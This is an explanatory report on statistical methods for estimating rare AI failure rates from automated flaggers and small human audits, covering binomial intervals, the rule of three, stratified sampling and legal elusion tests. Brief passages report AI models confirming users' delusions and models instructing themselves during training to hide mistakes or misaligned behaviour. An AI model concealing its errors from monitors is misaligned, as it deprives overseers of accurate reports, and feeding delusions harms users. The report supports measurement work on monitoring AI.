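# Estimating rare AI failure rates from automated flags and small human audits

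## What is being estimated and the terms needed

Estimating a rare AI failure rate means working out what share of an AI system's outputs are harmful when that share is far below one percent and people can read only a tiny fraction of them. An operator typically has a million or more conversations. A flagger, which is an automated classifier or a language model acting as judge, marks some of them as suspected failures, and people then check a few hundred. The operator must use the marks and the checks to estimate how common serious failures are and how far off that estimate could be.

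In this report, a failure is an output that meets a written definition of harmful or dangerous. The failure rate is the share of outputs in a stated population that are failures. An audit is a random sample of outputs that people check, and their verdicts count as the truth.

Developers already publish rates of this size. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Anthropic's Claude models to analyze 1,499,397 Claude.ai conversations. They found severe "reality distortion potential" (for example, the assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information) in 0.076% of them. A screening model had first discarded most of the conversations. In a separate test, it dropped about 12% of those that the full classifier rated moderate or severe on the study's scales. One person labelled 50 conversations to validate the full classifier, and its severity rating matched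 theirs exactly in 74% of comparisons.

The paper's confidence intervals are still narrow. For a related measure with an estimated rate of 0.048%, the interval runs from 0.045% to 0.052%. This interval accounts for random variation in which 1.5 million conversations were sampled, but not for the classifier's mistakes. Fifty labelled conversations would be unlikely to reveal false alarms that occur once in 2,000 conversations, yet false alarms at that frequency would account for two-thirds of a 0.076% rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as high-precision estimates.

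### What the rate is a share of

A rate needs a denominator, and much of the public record on AI failures has none. In September 2026 OpenAI released six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour alongside its *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, the company cautioned that these were individual instances and not evidence of how often misalignment occurs. User complaints don't show how often failures occur either. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), which describes the system used by the image-sharing platform Pinterest, notes that many harms are under-reported and that some users do not report content they were looking for. Pinterest therefore draws a probability sample from its viewing logs to estimate the share of user experiences that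 involve violating content.

The unit matters as much as the denominator. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in around 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages, a sevenfold difference. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, found a less visible case in the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts, or 1.2%, had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Users receive individual responses, but the card does not report how many responses were worse than the refusal, so a per-response rate cannot be calculated from it.

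The rate can describe past outputs or future ones. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) works with a fixed population of outputs, of which people label only some. In principle, someone could find the exact rate in such a population by checking every output. A developer deciding on a release wants to know about outputs that do not exist yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses one version of that problem, the probability that future use will produce a failure nobody has observed before. Using the rate in a fixed population to estimate a future rate requires either assuming that future traffic will resemble the sampled traffic or correcting for the difference.

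### One million conversations

An invented example with a fixed population keeps the arithmetic concrete. The operator has 1,000,000 conversations, and the flagger marks 2,000 of them. The marked conversations form the flagged pool and the other 998,000 the unflagged pool. The full truth looks like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Unflagged | 150 | 997,850 | 998,000 |
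| Total | 750 | 999,250 | 1,000,000 |

The operator knows the sizes of the two pools and nothing else in the table. The true failure rate is 750 in a million, or 0.075%. Four further terms come straight from the cells:

- Sensitivity is the share of failures that the flagger marks: 600 of 750, or 80%.
- Specificity is the share of harmless outputs that it leaves unmarked: 997,850 of 999,250, or 99.86%.
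- Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are failures: 600 of 2,000, or 30%.
- A missed failure is a failure in the unflagged pool. There are 150.

People check 600 conversations. Of 200 from the flagged pool, 60 prove harmful; of 400 from the unflagged pool, none do.

The flag count alone gives a failure rate of 0.2%, nearly three times the true rate, because most flags are false alarms. The raw audit rate is 10% (60 failures in 600 checks), or 133 times the true rate, because people took a third of their sample from the flagged pool, which holds only one conversation in 500. Combining the two sources gives a better estimate. If 30% of the flagged pool is harmful, that pool contains about 600 failures, or 0.06% of all conversations. This figure leaves out the failures that were never flagged, which people can estimate only by checking unflagged outputs.

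When failures are rare, the flag count is a poor measure of how much the failure rate has changed. Suppose the operator improves the system so that harmful conversations fall tenfold, to 75, while the flagger's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The flagger now marks 60 of the harmful conversations and about 1,401 harmless ones. Harmful conversations have fallen by 90%, but flags have fallen by only 27%. Precision has dropped from 30% to 4%, even though the flagger has not changed.

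The reason is visible in the formula for precision, where p is the failure rate:

precision = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

As p shrinks, so does the first term in the denominator, but the false-alarm term barely changes. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity catches 99 of the 100 sick people and flags 9,999 healthy people.

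### The binomial model

To get from an audit to a statement about the population, one needs a model of how audits vary. The standard one is the binomial. It assumes that people make n independent draws and that each draw has the same probability p of being a failure. The probability of finding exactly k failures is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For k = 0 the formula reduces to (1 − p)^n, the chance that every draw is harmless.

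If people instead drew all 600 conversations at random from the full million, without the split into 200 and 400, the chance of finding no failures with p = 0.00075 would be 0.99925^600, or about 64%. The chance of finding exactly one would be about 29%, and of two or more about 7.5%. The most likely result is therefore no failures and an estimate of zero. One failure would give an estimate of 1 in 600, or 0.167%, which is more than twice the true rate, and two would give 0.333%, so no possible result of this audit gives an estimate near 0.075%.

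Auditors normally do not draw the same conversation twice, which strictly requires a different formula (the hypergeometric), but with 600 draws from a million the difference is negligible. The independence assumption is easier to violate. Random draws from a list satisfy it well enough even when many conversations on the list are similar, but test prompts written in families from shared templates do not. Kaur calculates that with ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same family, the variance of the estimate nearly doubles, so 520 prompts give only as much precision as roughly 274 independent ones.

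### Confidence intervals, coverage and upper bounds

A confidence interval is a range that a fixed procedure computes from the audit data. The procedure's coverage is how often, over repeated audits, the range contains the true rate. With 95% coverage, one audit in twenty, on average, produces an interval that misses the true rate. Coverage describes the procedure, not the probability that the true rate lies inside the one interval the operator has. Calculating that probability requires a prior and a Bayesian method, and the resulting range is called a credible interval.

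An interval's actual coverage can differ from its stated coverage by an amount that depends on the true rate. Because failures come in whole numbers, a plot of coverage against the true rate has a saw-tooth shape for any method of computing the interval. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) illustrates this with samples of 20. It also describes a drawback of the "gold-standard" method, the Clopper–Pearson interval. This interval is exact, meaning that it is computed directly from the binomial formula and its coverage never falls below the stated level. The drawback is that its coverage is higher than stated for almost all true rates, which makes the intervals correspondingly wide.

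This caution becomes extreme in the low-rate case. An upper bound is a one-sided limit that the true rate exceeds in at most a stated share of repeated audits, usually 5%. When 600 random checks find no failures, the exact 95% upper bound is about 0.50%, close to 3 divided by 600, and any failure found raises it. If the true rate is 0.075%, the bound from 600 checks is therefore always correct, but it is also always at least 6.6 times the true rate.

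A two-sided interval also has a lower limit, and it divides the permitted error between the two ends. In the usual equal-tailed 95% interval, the true rate may lie above the upper end in at most 2.5% of audits and below the lower end in at most 2.5%, so the upper end is a 97.5% bound. For the clean audit of 600, that bound is 0.61%, while the one-sided 95% bound from the same data is 0.50%. Readers can therefore compare two published limits only if both state which convention they follow.

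Safety claims usually need only the upper bound. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns* says that, to release a system, the developer must eventually decide that the probability of a new failure is small enough. People relying on that decision suffer if the rate is higher than the developer believed, but lose little if it is lower. The lower bound matters to people arguing the opposite, such as a critic who wants to show that a system's failure rate is above what its operator promised.

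### Estimating a rate and certifying a limit

Estimating a failure rate means getting close to the true value, so errors in either direction count against the result. An operator is estimating when they want to know how many people the system harmed last month. Certifying is a narrower task, in which the audit has to show that the rate is below a limit set in advance.

An audit can be enough to certify that a system's failure rate is below a limit without giving a useful estimate of the rate. Suppose the limit is 0.5%. The operator needs enough random checks that a system failing at exactly that rate would show no failures at most 5% of the time, and 598 are enough. If the true rate is 0.075%, an audit of this size finds no failures about 64% of the time, and the operator can then certify the system. But the estimated rate from that audit is zero, which doesn't help distinguish a true rate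 of 0.075% from one of 0.01%.

Tightening the limit to 0.1% raises the required audit to 2,995 checks with no failures. The system's true rate of 0.075% still meets the limit, but an audit of that size will find no failures only 11% of the time. An acceptable system will usually fail a test that demands zero failures unless its true rate is far below the limit.

Kaur separates both tasks from a third, detecting a difference between two models. At a harm rate of 1%, requiring 299 clean prompts keeps the risk of a false certificate below 5%. An evaluator needs roughly 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved that rate. A developer may therefore have enough evidence to say that a model's harm rate is below 1%, but no good evidence that it improved on the previous model.

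### The expected number of failures

At low rates, all these calculations depend on n × p, the expected number of failures in an audit. For 600 random checks, that number is 0.45 if the system fails 0.075% of the time and 60 if it fails 10% of the time. The standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of the failure rate, is the square root of (1 − p)/(n × p), which is about 149% at the lower rate and 12% at the higher one.

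*Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues that relative error matters most. An error of 0.1 percentage point hardly matters to an estimate of 10%, but is larger than the whole failure rate in the example. To keep relative error constant, the number of checks must grow in inverse proportion to the rate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, had this problem with a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on a task where the failure was an insecure way of comparing two secret tokens. Two thousand outputs each from the original model and a version with extra security training typically contained no failures, which gives only an upper limit on each rate. Telling the two models apart by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand outputs.

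Even very large samples can miss rare failures. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used automated graders to analyse about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They point out that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The expected number of such failures is 0.1, and the chance of seeing at least one is under 10%. In the example, the chance of seeing at least one failure in the 600 random checks is 36%.

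## Drawing the audit and why unflagged outputs must be checked

Because there are so few failures to find, the checkers need to agree on what counts as a failure, and the operator needs to choose the right logs to sample, before anyone reads a conversation. Both decisions change the estimated rate.

### The written definition

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) studied AI systems that turn a question into a database query in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. The usual test counts an answer as correct if it returns the same table as a reference query on one sample database. A stricter test compares the two queries on dozens of databases. For one model, Kwai-AutoSQL-32B, the same procedure for withholding doubtful answers let through wrong answers on 9.8% of questions by the usual test and 20.0% by the stricter one. When two human experts judged one run of the model, the figure was 17.2%.

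When failures are rare, borderline cases can easily outnumber clear ones. Suppose the example has 750 harmful conversations and another 1,000 in which the assistant gave dangerous advice and then withdrew it. Counting those 1,000 as failures would raise the failure rate from 0.075% to 0.175%. The definition of failure therefore needs a rule for such cases, written before the checkers start work.

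### Response, conversation or user

Suppose the million conversations took place in one week, that 200,000 users held five each, and that each conversation contains eight responses. If every harmful conversation contains one harmful response and belongs to a different user, the same 750 events give three rates:

| Unit | Number in the week | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 8,000,000 | 750 | 0.009% |
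| Conversation | 1,000,000 | 750 | 0.075% |
| User | 200,000 | 750 | 0.375% |

The highest rate is forty times the lowest. The user rate also depends on how failures cluster. If 250 users had three harmful conversations each, it would be 0.125%. It also grows with the length of the period. If failures occurred at random, someone holding five conversations a week would have a 0.4% chance of encountering one in a week and about an 18% chance in a year. A user rate is close to meaningless unless it states a period, as OpenAI did by attaching "active in a given week" to its 0.07%.

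The right unit to audit depends on the harm. Instructions for a weapon can do their damage in one response. A conversation in which the assistant feeds a delusion over thirty turns may contain no single response that meets the definition, so people have to judge the whole conversation. The flags have to apply to the same unit. If the flagger marks responses while people judge conversations, the operator needs a rule that assigns each conversation to one pool. For example, a single marked response could put the whole conversation in the flagged pool.

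### Period, traffic and the list

A failure rate describes the traffic on which it was measured. Williams and colleagues are fairly explicit about the traffic in their deployment simulations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the conversations date from August 2025 through March 2026, and the new model rewrites only the next response in each. The simulations therefore estimate a rate per next response for those months' traffic, in conversations that an older model had conducted up to that point. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at real usage, so nobody could adjust the population afterwards to improve the match.

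Other published rates cover narrower populations than they may appear to. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* reports that OpenAI monitored summaries that models wrote during training, and detected models instructing themselves to hide mistakes or misaligned behaviour in 2.15% of the summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. These are rates per monitored training summary, not per task or for deployed models.

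In practice, the population is the list of conversations the operator samples from. Conversations that customers have deleted, or that the operator has agreed not to store, can't enter the sample, so the estimated rate doesn't cover them. Duplicates also distort the rate, because a conversation listed twice has twice the chance of selection.

### Three ways to spend 600 checks

With the list fixed, the operator can send people to the flagged pool only, to a random sample of everything, or to separate random samples from the two pools. The number of failures they should expect to find differs enormously:

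| Design | Flagged failures expected | Missed failures expected |
|---|---|---|
| 600 from the flagged pool | 180 | 0 |
| 600 from all conversations | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 200 flagged, 400 unflagged | 60 | 0.06 |

Checking only flagged conversations gives no information about the failures the flagger misses. It does measure precision well: six hundred checks would estimate the 30% precision to within about three percentage points. They would also give a lower bound on the failure rate, since the system fails at least as often as the flagger catches it failing.

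A random sample of all conversations gives an unbiased estimate of the overall failure rate and a valid upper bound on it, however bad the flagger is, because the sample is drawn without using the flags. But a sample of 600 contains only 1.2 flagged conversations on average, so the operator can't estimate the flagger's precision or learn much else about it.

Sampling flagged and unflagged outputs separately makes use of the flags without assuming they are accurate. People check a random sample from each pool, and the operator weights each result by the size of its pool. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* makes the same point about grouping outputs by a model's stated confidence, where the estimate stays unbiased even if the confidence is badly wrong, because the sampling within each group is random. In the example, the standard error of the estimated failure rate falls from 0.112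 percentage points with 600 random checks to 0.062 with the 200/400 split.

Even with that improvement, a single audit is unlikely to produce an estimate near the true rate of 0.075%, although the average over many audits is correct. About 99% of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged pool. In 94% of audits, the 400 checks of that pool find no failures, and the estimate is around 0.06%, which is somewhat too low. In nearly all other audits, they find one failure, which represents 2,495 conversations and raises the estimate to about 0.31%.

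Splitting the audit between flagged and unflagged conversations doesn't help an operator who only wants to certify an upper limit on the failure rate. If 600 randomly chosen conversations are checked and none is a failure, the limit is 0.50%. If 200 of those checks are used to measure the flagger's precision and the other 400 find no failures among unflagged conversations, missed failures could still make up 0.74% of all conversations, before counting any failures among the flagged ones.

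Checking the same number of outputs from each group is usually a poor choice. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to a multiple-choice test and found a typical error of 4.56 percentage points when 200 labels were split equally among confidence groups, compared with 2.46 when they were split in proportion to group size. In the example, however, a strictly proportional split would give the flagged pool one of the 600 checks, which is too few. If the operator knew the true rates, checking about 42 flagged and 558 unflagged outputs would minimize the variance of the estimate.

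### Why flagged labels cannot bound the missed failures

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that no analysis can recover the missed failures if an operator has checked only flagged conversations. They study a filter that picks items out of a large collection for review. Here, the flagger is the filter, and the unflagged pool is what it leaves behind.

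Suppose a procedure uses the flagger's mark on every conversation and any number of human labels, all from the flagged pool, to compute an upper bound on missed failures as a share of all conversations. If the bound holds in at least 95% of audits whatever the true labels are, then in at least 95% of audits it must be at least as large as the unflagged share of conversations. In the example the bound would have to be 99.8%, which the operator already knew before the audit.

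The proof compares two worlds with identical flagged conversations. In the first, 150 of the 998,000 unflagged conversations are harmful, and in the second, all of them are. The procedure receives labels only from the flagged pool, so it has the same input in both worlds and produces the same output (or the same distribution of outputs, if it involves random choices). To be valid in the second world, the bound must be at least 99.8% in at least 95% of audits, so it is at least 99.8% just as often in the first.

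Nobody believes in the second world, but the same argument works with a milder alternative. The overall failure rate would be 0.21% if the unflagged pool contained 1,500 missed failures and 1.56% if it contained 15,000. People checking only flagged conversations would see exactly the same thing in both cases.

An outside assumption, usually about the flagger's sensitivity, can make it possible to estimate the failure rate without checking unflagged outputs. If the operator knew that the flagger catches 80% of failures, then 600 flagged failures would imply 750 in total. But someone still has to measure that 80% on a set of failures that includes ones the flagger missed, and it has to hold for current traffic as well as for that set. This approach is consistent with the theorem, but the resulting bound is only as reliable as the assumption.

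Auditors also need to choose the unflagged conversations at random. After the 600 checks in the example, the labels alone show only that the million conversations contain between 60 and 999,460 failures, because the 999,400 unread conversations could all be harmless or all be failures. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives such limits and distinguishes them from confidence intervals, which depend on how the sample was drawn. Random selection makes the 400 clean checks informative, because if 1% of the unflagged pool were harmful, 400 random draws would all come back harmless less than 2% of the time. This calculation would not apply if someone had picked the 400 conversations because they were short.

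### An audit with a never-examined pool

Liu and colleagues also ran an audit of this kind on their benchmark's answer key. Each of the 508 questions has a reference query, and some of those queries are wrong. An AI reviewer had examined the questions on which the stricter test rejected a model's answer. It flagged 73 of them as having a suspect reference query and did not flag the other 130. It did not examine the remaining 305 questions because the test had rejected no answers to them.

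Two experts checked all 73 flagged questions and 40 chosen at random from each of the other groups. They saw the items in shuffled order, without the AI's verdict or any sign of which group an item came from. They had to run each query instead of just reading it.

| Group | Questions | Checked | Defective | Estimated defects in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 73 | 73 | 40 | 40 |
| Examined, not flagged | 130 | 40 | 8 | 26 |
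| Never examined | 305 | 40 | 3 | 23 |

The estimates add up to about 89 defective queries, or 17.5% of the benchmark. An audit of the flagged questions alone would have found 40, or 7.9%. More than half of the estimated defects were in questions that the AI reviewer hadn't flagged, even though its precision was 55%.

Liu and colleagues give an interval of 12.2% to 22.8% for the overall rate. The experts checked every flagged question, so that group contributes no sampling error. Three quarters of the variance comes from the never-examined group. Three defects in 40 is little evidence, so the exact interval for that group alone is wide, from 1.6% to 20.4%, or about 5 to 62 defective queries. The overall interval is symmetric around the estimate and probably understates how much higher the rate could be.

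The handling of borderline verdicts also affected this comparison. The defect rate was 34.8 points higher in the flagged group than in the group that was examined but not flagged. Excluding verdicts that the first expert had marked as borderline raised the gap to 44.0 points, and excluding those that either expert had marked raised it to 60.2. Liu and colleagues had not chosen between these two rules in advance.

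Many AI monitoring systems also have a group that is never examined, such as the conversations that Sharma and colleagues' screening model discarded. These conversations belong in the unflagged pool, but an audit misses them if it samples only what reached the final classifier. Such audits will also be much harder than this one, because at the example's rate of missed failures, 40 checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding none.

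### Sampling the discarded pile in legal review

Lawyers have dealt with a similar problem for years. In American litigation, a party may have to search a million emails and hand over the relevant ones. Lawyers use keywords or a trained classifier to select candidates, and nobody reads most of the rest. Using a classifier for this is called technology-assisted review, or TAR. To estimate how much the search missed, reviewers read a random sample of the discarded documents. They call this an elusion test, and the share of discarded documents that are relevant is the elusion rate.

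*There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, explains that when relevant documents are very scarce, a random sample of everything must be burdensomely large to yield useful estimates. This is the reason for the practice, and it applies to AI failures too. The test is no longer confined to classifiers. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Don’t Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018) summarises a case in which a federal court in Illinois applied the test's principles to an ordinary keyword search in August 2018.

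Some customs from legal review are less worth copying. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, a size that gives 95% confidence with a margin of error of two percentage points. In the example, two percentage points of the unflagged pool is almost 20,000 conversations, far more than the 150 failures the pool contains. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) objects that quoting such a margin also wrongly implies that it applies to recall, the legal field's word for sensitivity. Another custom is to sample the discarded documents, retrain the classifier if any are relevant, and repeat until a sample contains nothing relevant. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes a team more likely to stop on a lucky sample.

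A low elusion rate can still mean many missed documents. In July 2023 Favro, as the court's special master in the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, ruled on a test in which Deal Genius had found 2 relevant documents among 2,397 from its discarded pile. That elusion rate, 0.08%, is far below the 2% that the order mentions as a possible benchmark. In a pile of 662,502 documents, however, it implies about 530 missed ones, compared with the 54 that the searches in dispute had produced. The exact 95% interval for the number missed is roughly 70 to 2,000.

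One further search then turned up 28 relevant documents, none of which had been in the sample. Favro took this as a reason to doubt the test, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a properly drawn sample of that size would miss all 28 about 89% of the time. The order's other complaint is stronger. Deal Genius had exported two people's entire mailboxes, which added perhaps hundreds of thousands of emails from outside the period at issue to the pile. An AI operator could make the same mistake by leaving automated test traffic in the logs. In the example, a million such conversations would halve the rate of missed failures without preventing any of them.

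Calculating recall from the elusion rate also requires knowing how many relevant documents the search found. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that if 1% of a collection is relevant and an audit certifies that at most 0.5% of the collection is both relevant and missed, recall could still be as low as 50%. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* therefore recommends sampling the reviewed documents as well as the discarded ones.

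Even with both samples, the usual interval for recall is unreliable. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, simulated legal searches in collections of at least 500,000 documents, of which between 0.3% and 11.5% were relevant. Normal-approximation intervals with a stated coverage of 95% contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average. One cause is that when a sample of the discarded documents contains no relevant ones, its estimated variance is zero, so the interval becomes "1 ± 0", or perfect recall with no uncertainty. Another is that the interval is symmetric but the real uncertainty is not. In the 2009 round of TREC, a public evaluation of search systems, the method gave one team an upper limit of 107% recall.

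Failures in the example are rarer than relevant documents in any of these simulations, and the method's interval for the flagger's sensitivity almost never contains the true value of 80%. If none of the 400 unflagged outputs checked is a failure, the estimate is exactly 100%. If one is a failure, the estimate drops to about 19%, with an upper limit near 50%.

Webber also notes that a team reporting only its estimated recall has a perverse incentive to check a smaller sample, which is less likely to turn up something the team missed. Cutting the unflagged checks in the example from 400 to 100 raises the chance of a perfect recall estimate from 94% to 98.5%. For teams that want a narrow interval on recall, Webber found that putting about 80% of the checks into the discarded pile came close to the best split across the cases tested, though it made the estimate of precision less certain.

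## Intervals from a random audit, including one that finds no failures

In the simplest audit, people ignore the flags and check n outputs drawn at random from the whole population. If they find k failures, the estimated failure rate is k/n. The binomial model gives the probability of each k for any true rate p, and interval methods use it to infer a range for p from the observed k. The common methods give similar ranges when the audit finds many failures, but for 600 checks with no failures, their nominal 95% upper limits range from zero to 0.79%.

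### Three formulas

Most textbooks teach the Wald interval. With p̂ for k/n and z for 1.96, the multiplier for 95% confidence, it is

p̂ ± z × √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

The square root is the standard error, estimated entirely from the sample. If k is zero, then p̂ and the standard error are also zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether the audit checked ten items or ten thousand. Webber found the same problem in legal searches, where it produced estimates of perfect recall with no uncertainty.

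The Wilson interval, from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate rate p instead of from p̂. It contains every p that satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ z × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Solving the quadratic gives the two limits:

[ k + z²/2 ± z√n × √( p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/(4n) ) ] / (n + z²)

With no failures, the limits are 0 and z²/(n + z²), which is 0.64% for 600 checks.

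The Clopper–Pearson interval, which the opening section introduced as the standard exact interval, drops the normal approximation. Take a candidate rate p and compute two binomial probabilities, the chance of k or more failures and the chance of k or fewer. If either is below 2.5%, discard that p. The rates that survive form the interval, so its ends solve

P(k or more failures, at the lower limit) = 0.025

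P(k or fewer failures, at the upper limit) = 0.025

Statistical software computes the lower limit as the 2.5% quantile of the beta distribution Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the upper limit as the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). When k is zero, the lower limit is zero.

Suppose an audit of 600 checks finds one failure. If the true rate were 0.925%, such an audit would find one failure or none only 2.5% of the time, so 0.925% is the upper limit. If the true rate were 0.0042%, such an audit would find at least one failure only 2.5% of the time, so 0.0042% is the lower limit.

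Statisticians call this "inverting" the tail probabilities. The interval excludes the true rate only when the audit result falls in one of two tails, and at the true rate each tail has a probability of at most 2.5%. The interval therefore misses the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever n and p are.

### Coverage at a rate of 0.1%

When the expected number of failures is small, a calculator is enough to work out the coverage of all three intervals. With 500 checks and a true failure rate of 0.1%, the expected number of failures is 0.5, and the chance of finding none is 0.999^500, or 60.6%. The table gives the chance of each result and the interval each method produces from it, with limits in percent.

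| Failures found | Chance | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.6% | 0 to 0 (misses) | 0 to 0.76 | 0 to 0.74 |
| 1 | 30.3% | −0.19 to 0.59 | 0.035 to 1.12 | 0.005 to 1.11 |
| 2 | 7.6% | −0.15 to 0.95 | 0.110 to 1.45 (misses) | 0.048 to 1.44 |
| 3 | 1.3% | −0.08 to 1.28 | 0.204 to 1.75 (misses) | 0.124 to 1.74 (misses) |
| 4 | 0.2% | 0.02 to 1.58 | 0.312 to 2.04 (misses) | 0.218 to 2.04 (misses) |

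About one audit in 6,000 finds five or more failures, and all three intervals then exclude the true rate of 0.1%. Each method's coverage is the sum of the probabilities of the rows where its interval contains 0.1%, which is 39.3% for Wald, 91.0% for Wilson and 98.6% for Clopper–Pearson.

Almost all of Wald's shortfall in coverage comes from the first row. An operator using the Wald interval would report a rate of exactly zero in three audits out of five. Wald does slightly worse in the shared example, where its interval contains the true rate of 0.075% only 36% of the time with 600 random checks.

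Wilson errs differently: it misses when the audit finds two or more failures, because its lower limit then sits above the true rate (only just, at 0.110%, when there are two). Here it misses 9% of the time at the lower end, where an equal-tailed interval should miss at most 2.5% of the time, and never at the upper end. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* points out that researchers usually plot the coverage of both ends together, which makes Wilson look better than it does when each end is plotted separately.

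In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (2001), Brown, Cai and DasGupta locate the worst of these dips. For large n, Wilson's coverage falls to 83.8% when the true rate is about 0.1765/n. For 600 checks that is 0.029%, a plausible failure rate, and finding a single failure puts the lower limit above the true rate. They remedy this by replacing the lower limit with one based on the Poisson distribution when k is very small. In the table, this would reduce the lower limit for two failures from 0.110% to 0.071% and raise Wilson's coverage to 98.6%.

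A two-sided Wilson interval is still safe enough for a safety claim, since its errors overstate the failure rate. The one-sided version is less safe. With the one-sided multiplier of 1.645, Wilson's 95% upper bound for 600 clean checks is 0.45%, but a system failing at just above that rate would produce a clean audit 6.7% of the time, more than the 5% a 95% bound should allow.

### More checks do not reliably rescue Wald

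Wald's interval can have poor coverage even when the audit is large. Brown and colleagues give an example with a true rate of 0.5%, where coverage rises slowly to 94.5% as the audit grows to 591 checks, then drops to 79.2% at 592.

Coverage drops because of audits that find exactly one failure. Their Wald upper limit is just above the true rate of 0.5% with 591 checks but just below it with 592. At 592, all of these audits therefore miss the true rate, and they make up 15% of all audits. Coverage recovers as the audit grows, then drops again to 85.2% at 954 checks. In the shared example, the first such drop comes at about 3,950 checks, far more than the 600 that people can do.

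Textbooks warn about this, but Brown and colleagues found the warnings in eleven popular ones of little use. A typical rule permits the Wald interval when n × p is at least 5, or at least 10, which an operator cannot verify without knowing p. If p is 0.075%, the threshold of 5 requires 6,667 checks. Even meeting the rule does not guarantee the intended coverage. As n grows, the lowest coverage among rates that satisfy it is at most 87.5% for the threshold of 5 and 92.6% for the threshold of 10.

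### The bound from a clean audit

When no failures turn up, the exact upper bound has a simple formula. The chance of a clean audit at rate p is (1 − p)^n. The one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which that chance equals 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 600 checks this gives 0.498%. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is very nearly 3/n. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it needs no calculator. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* The rule gives 0.500% for 600 checks, and its result is always slightly too high.

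The rule spread through medicine because doctors face the same problem as AI operators. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths. Fifty operations without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as nearly 6%. Kaur applies the exact version to tests of AI models. If a model had no failures on the largest prompt suite in the review, which has 2,100 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.14%.

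Cook observes in *First time seeing a rare event* that this zero-event bound shrinks unusually fast as the sample grows. Doubling the number of clean checks halves the bound, and 1,200 clean checks would give 0.25%. Halving the width of an ordinary confidence interval takes four times as many checks, because the width falls with the square root of the sample size. However, the zero-event bound applies only if the audit finds no failures, which is less likely in a larger audit.

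The first failure raises the bound by more than half. The constant 3 gives way to a larger one, which depends on how many failures people found:

| Failures in 600 checks | Approximate bound | Exact 95% upper bound | Chance if the true rate is 0.075% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 0.50% | 64% |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 0.79% | 29% |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 1.05% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 1.29% | 1.0% |

The same system can therefore end up with a bound of 0.50% or 1.05% depending on the luck of the draw.

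*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticizes the rule of three because it stops being simple once there is a failure and because its pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. The constants above mostly fix the first problem, but the second is harder to fix. Suppose the 600 clean checks are 300 from each of two equally large groups of users. Each group's bound is 0.99%, so averaging the two gives 0.99% for the whole population, while pooling the 600 checks gives 0.50%. The averaged bound is too high because the true overall rate can exceed it only if at least one group's rate exceeds its own bound, and exceeding it by much usually requires both to do so. The same problem arises whenever an audit samples flagged and unflagged outputs separately.

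The exact method also gives an uninformative lower limit when an audit finds no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) used Clopper–Pearson intervals to bound the probability that a language model produces harmful output. When the samples contained no harmful outputs, the lower limit was zero, which the paper calls trivial. A critic can't use such an audit to show that the system's failure rate is above zero, but the operator can still use the upper limit to support a safety claim.

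### What the bound does not mean

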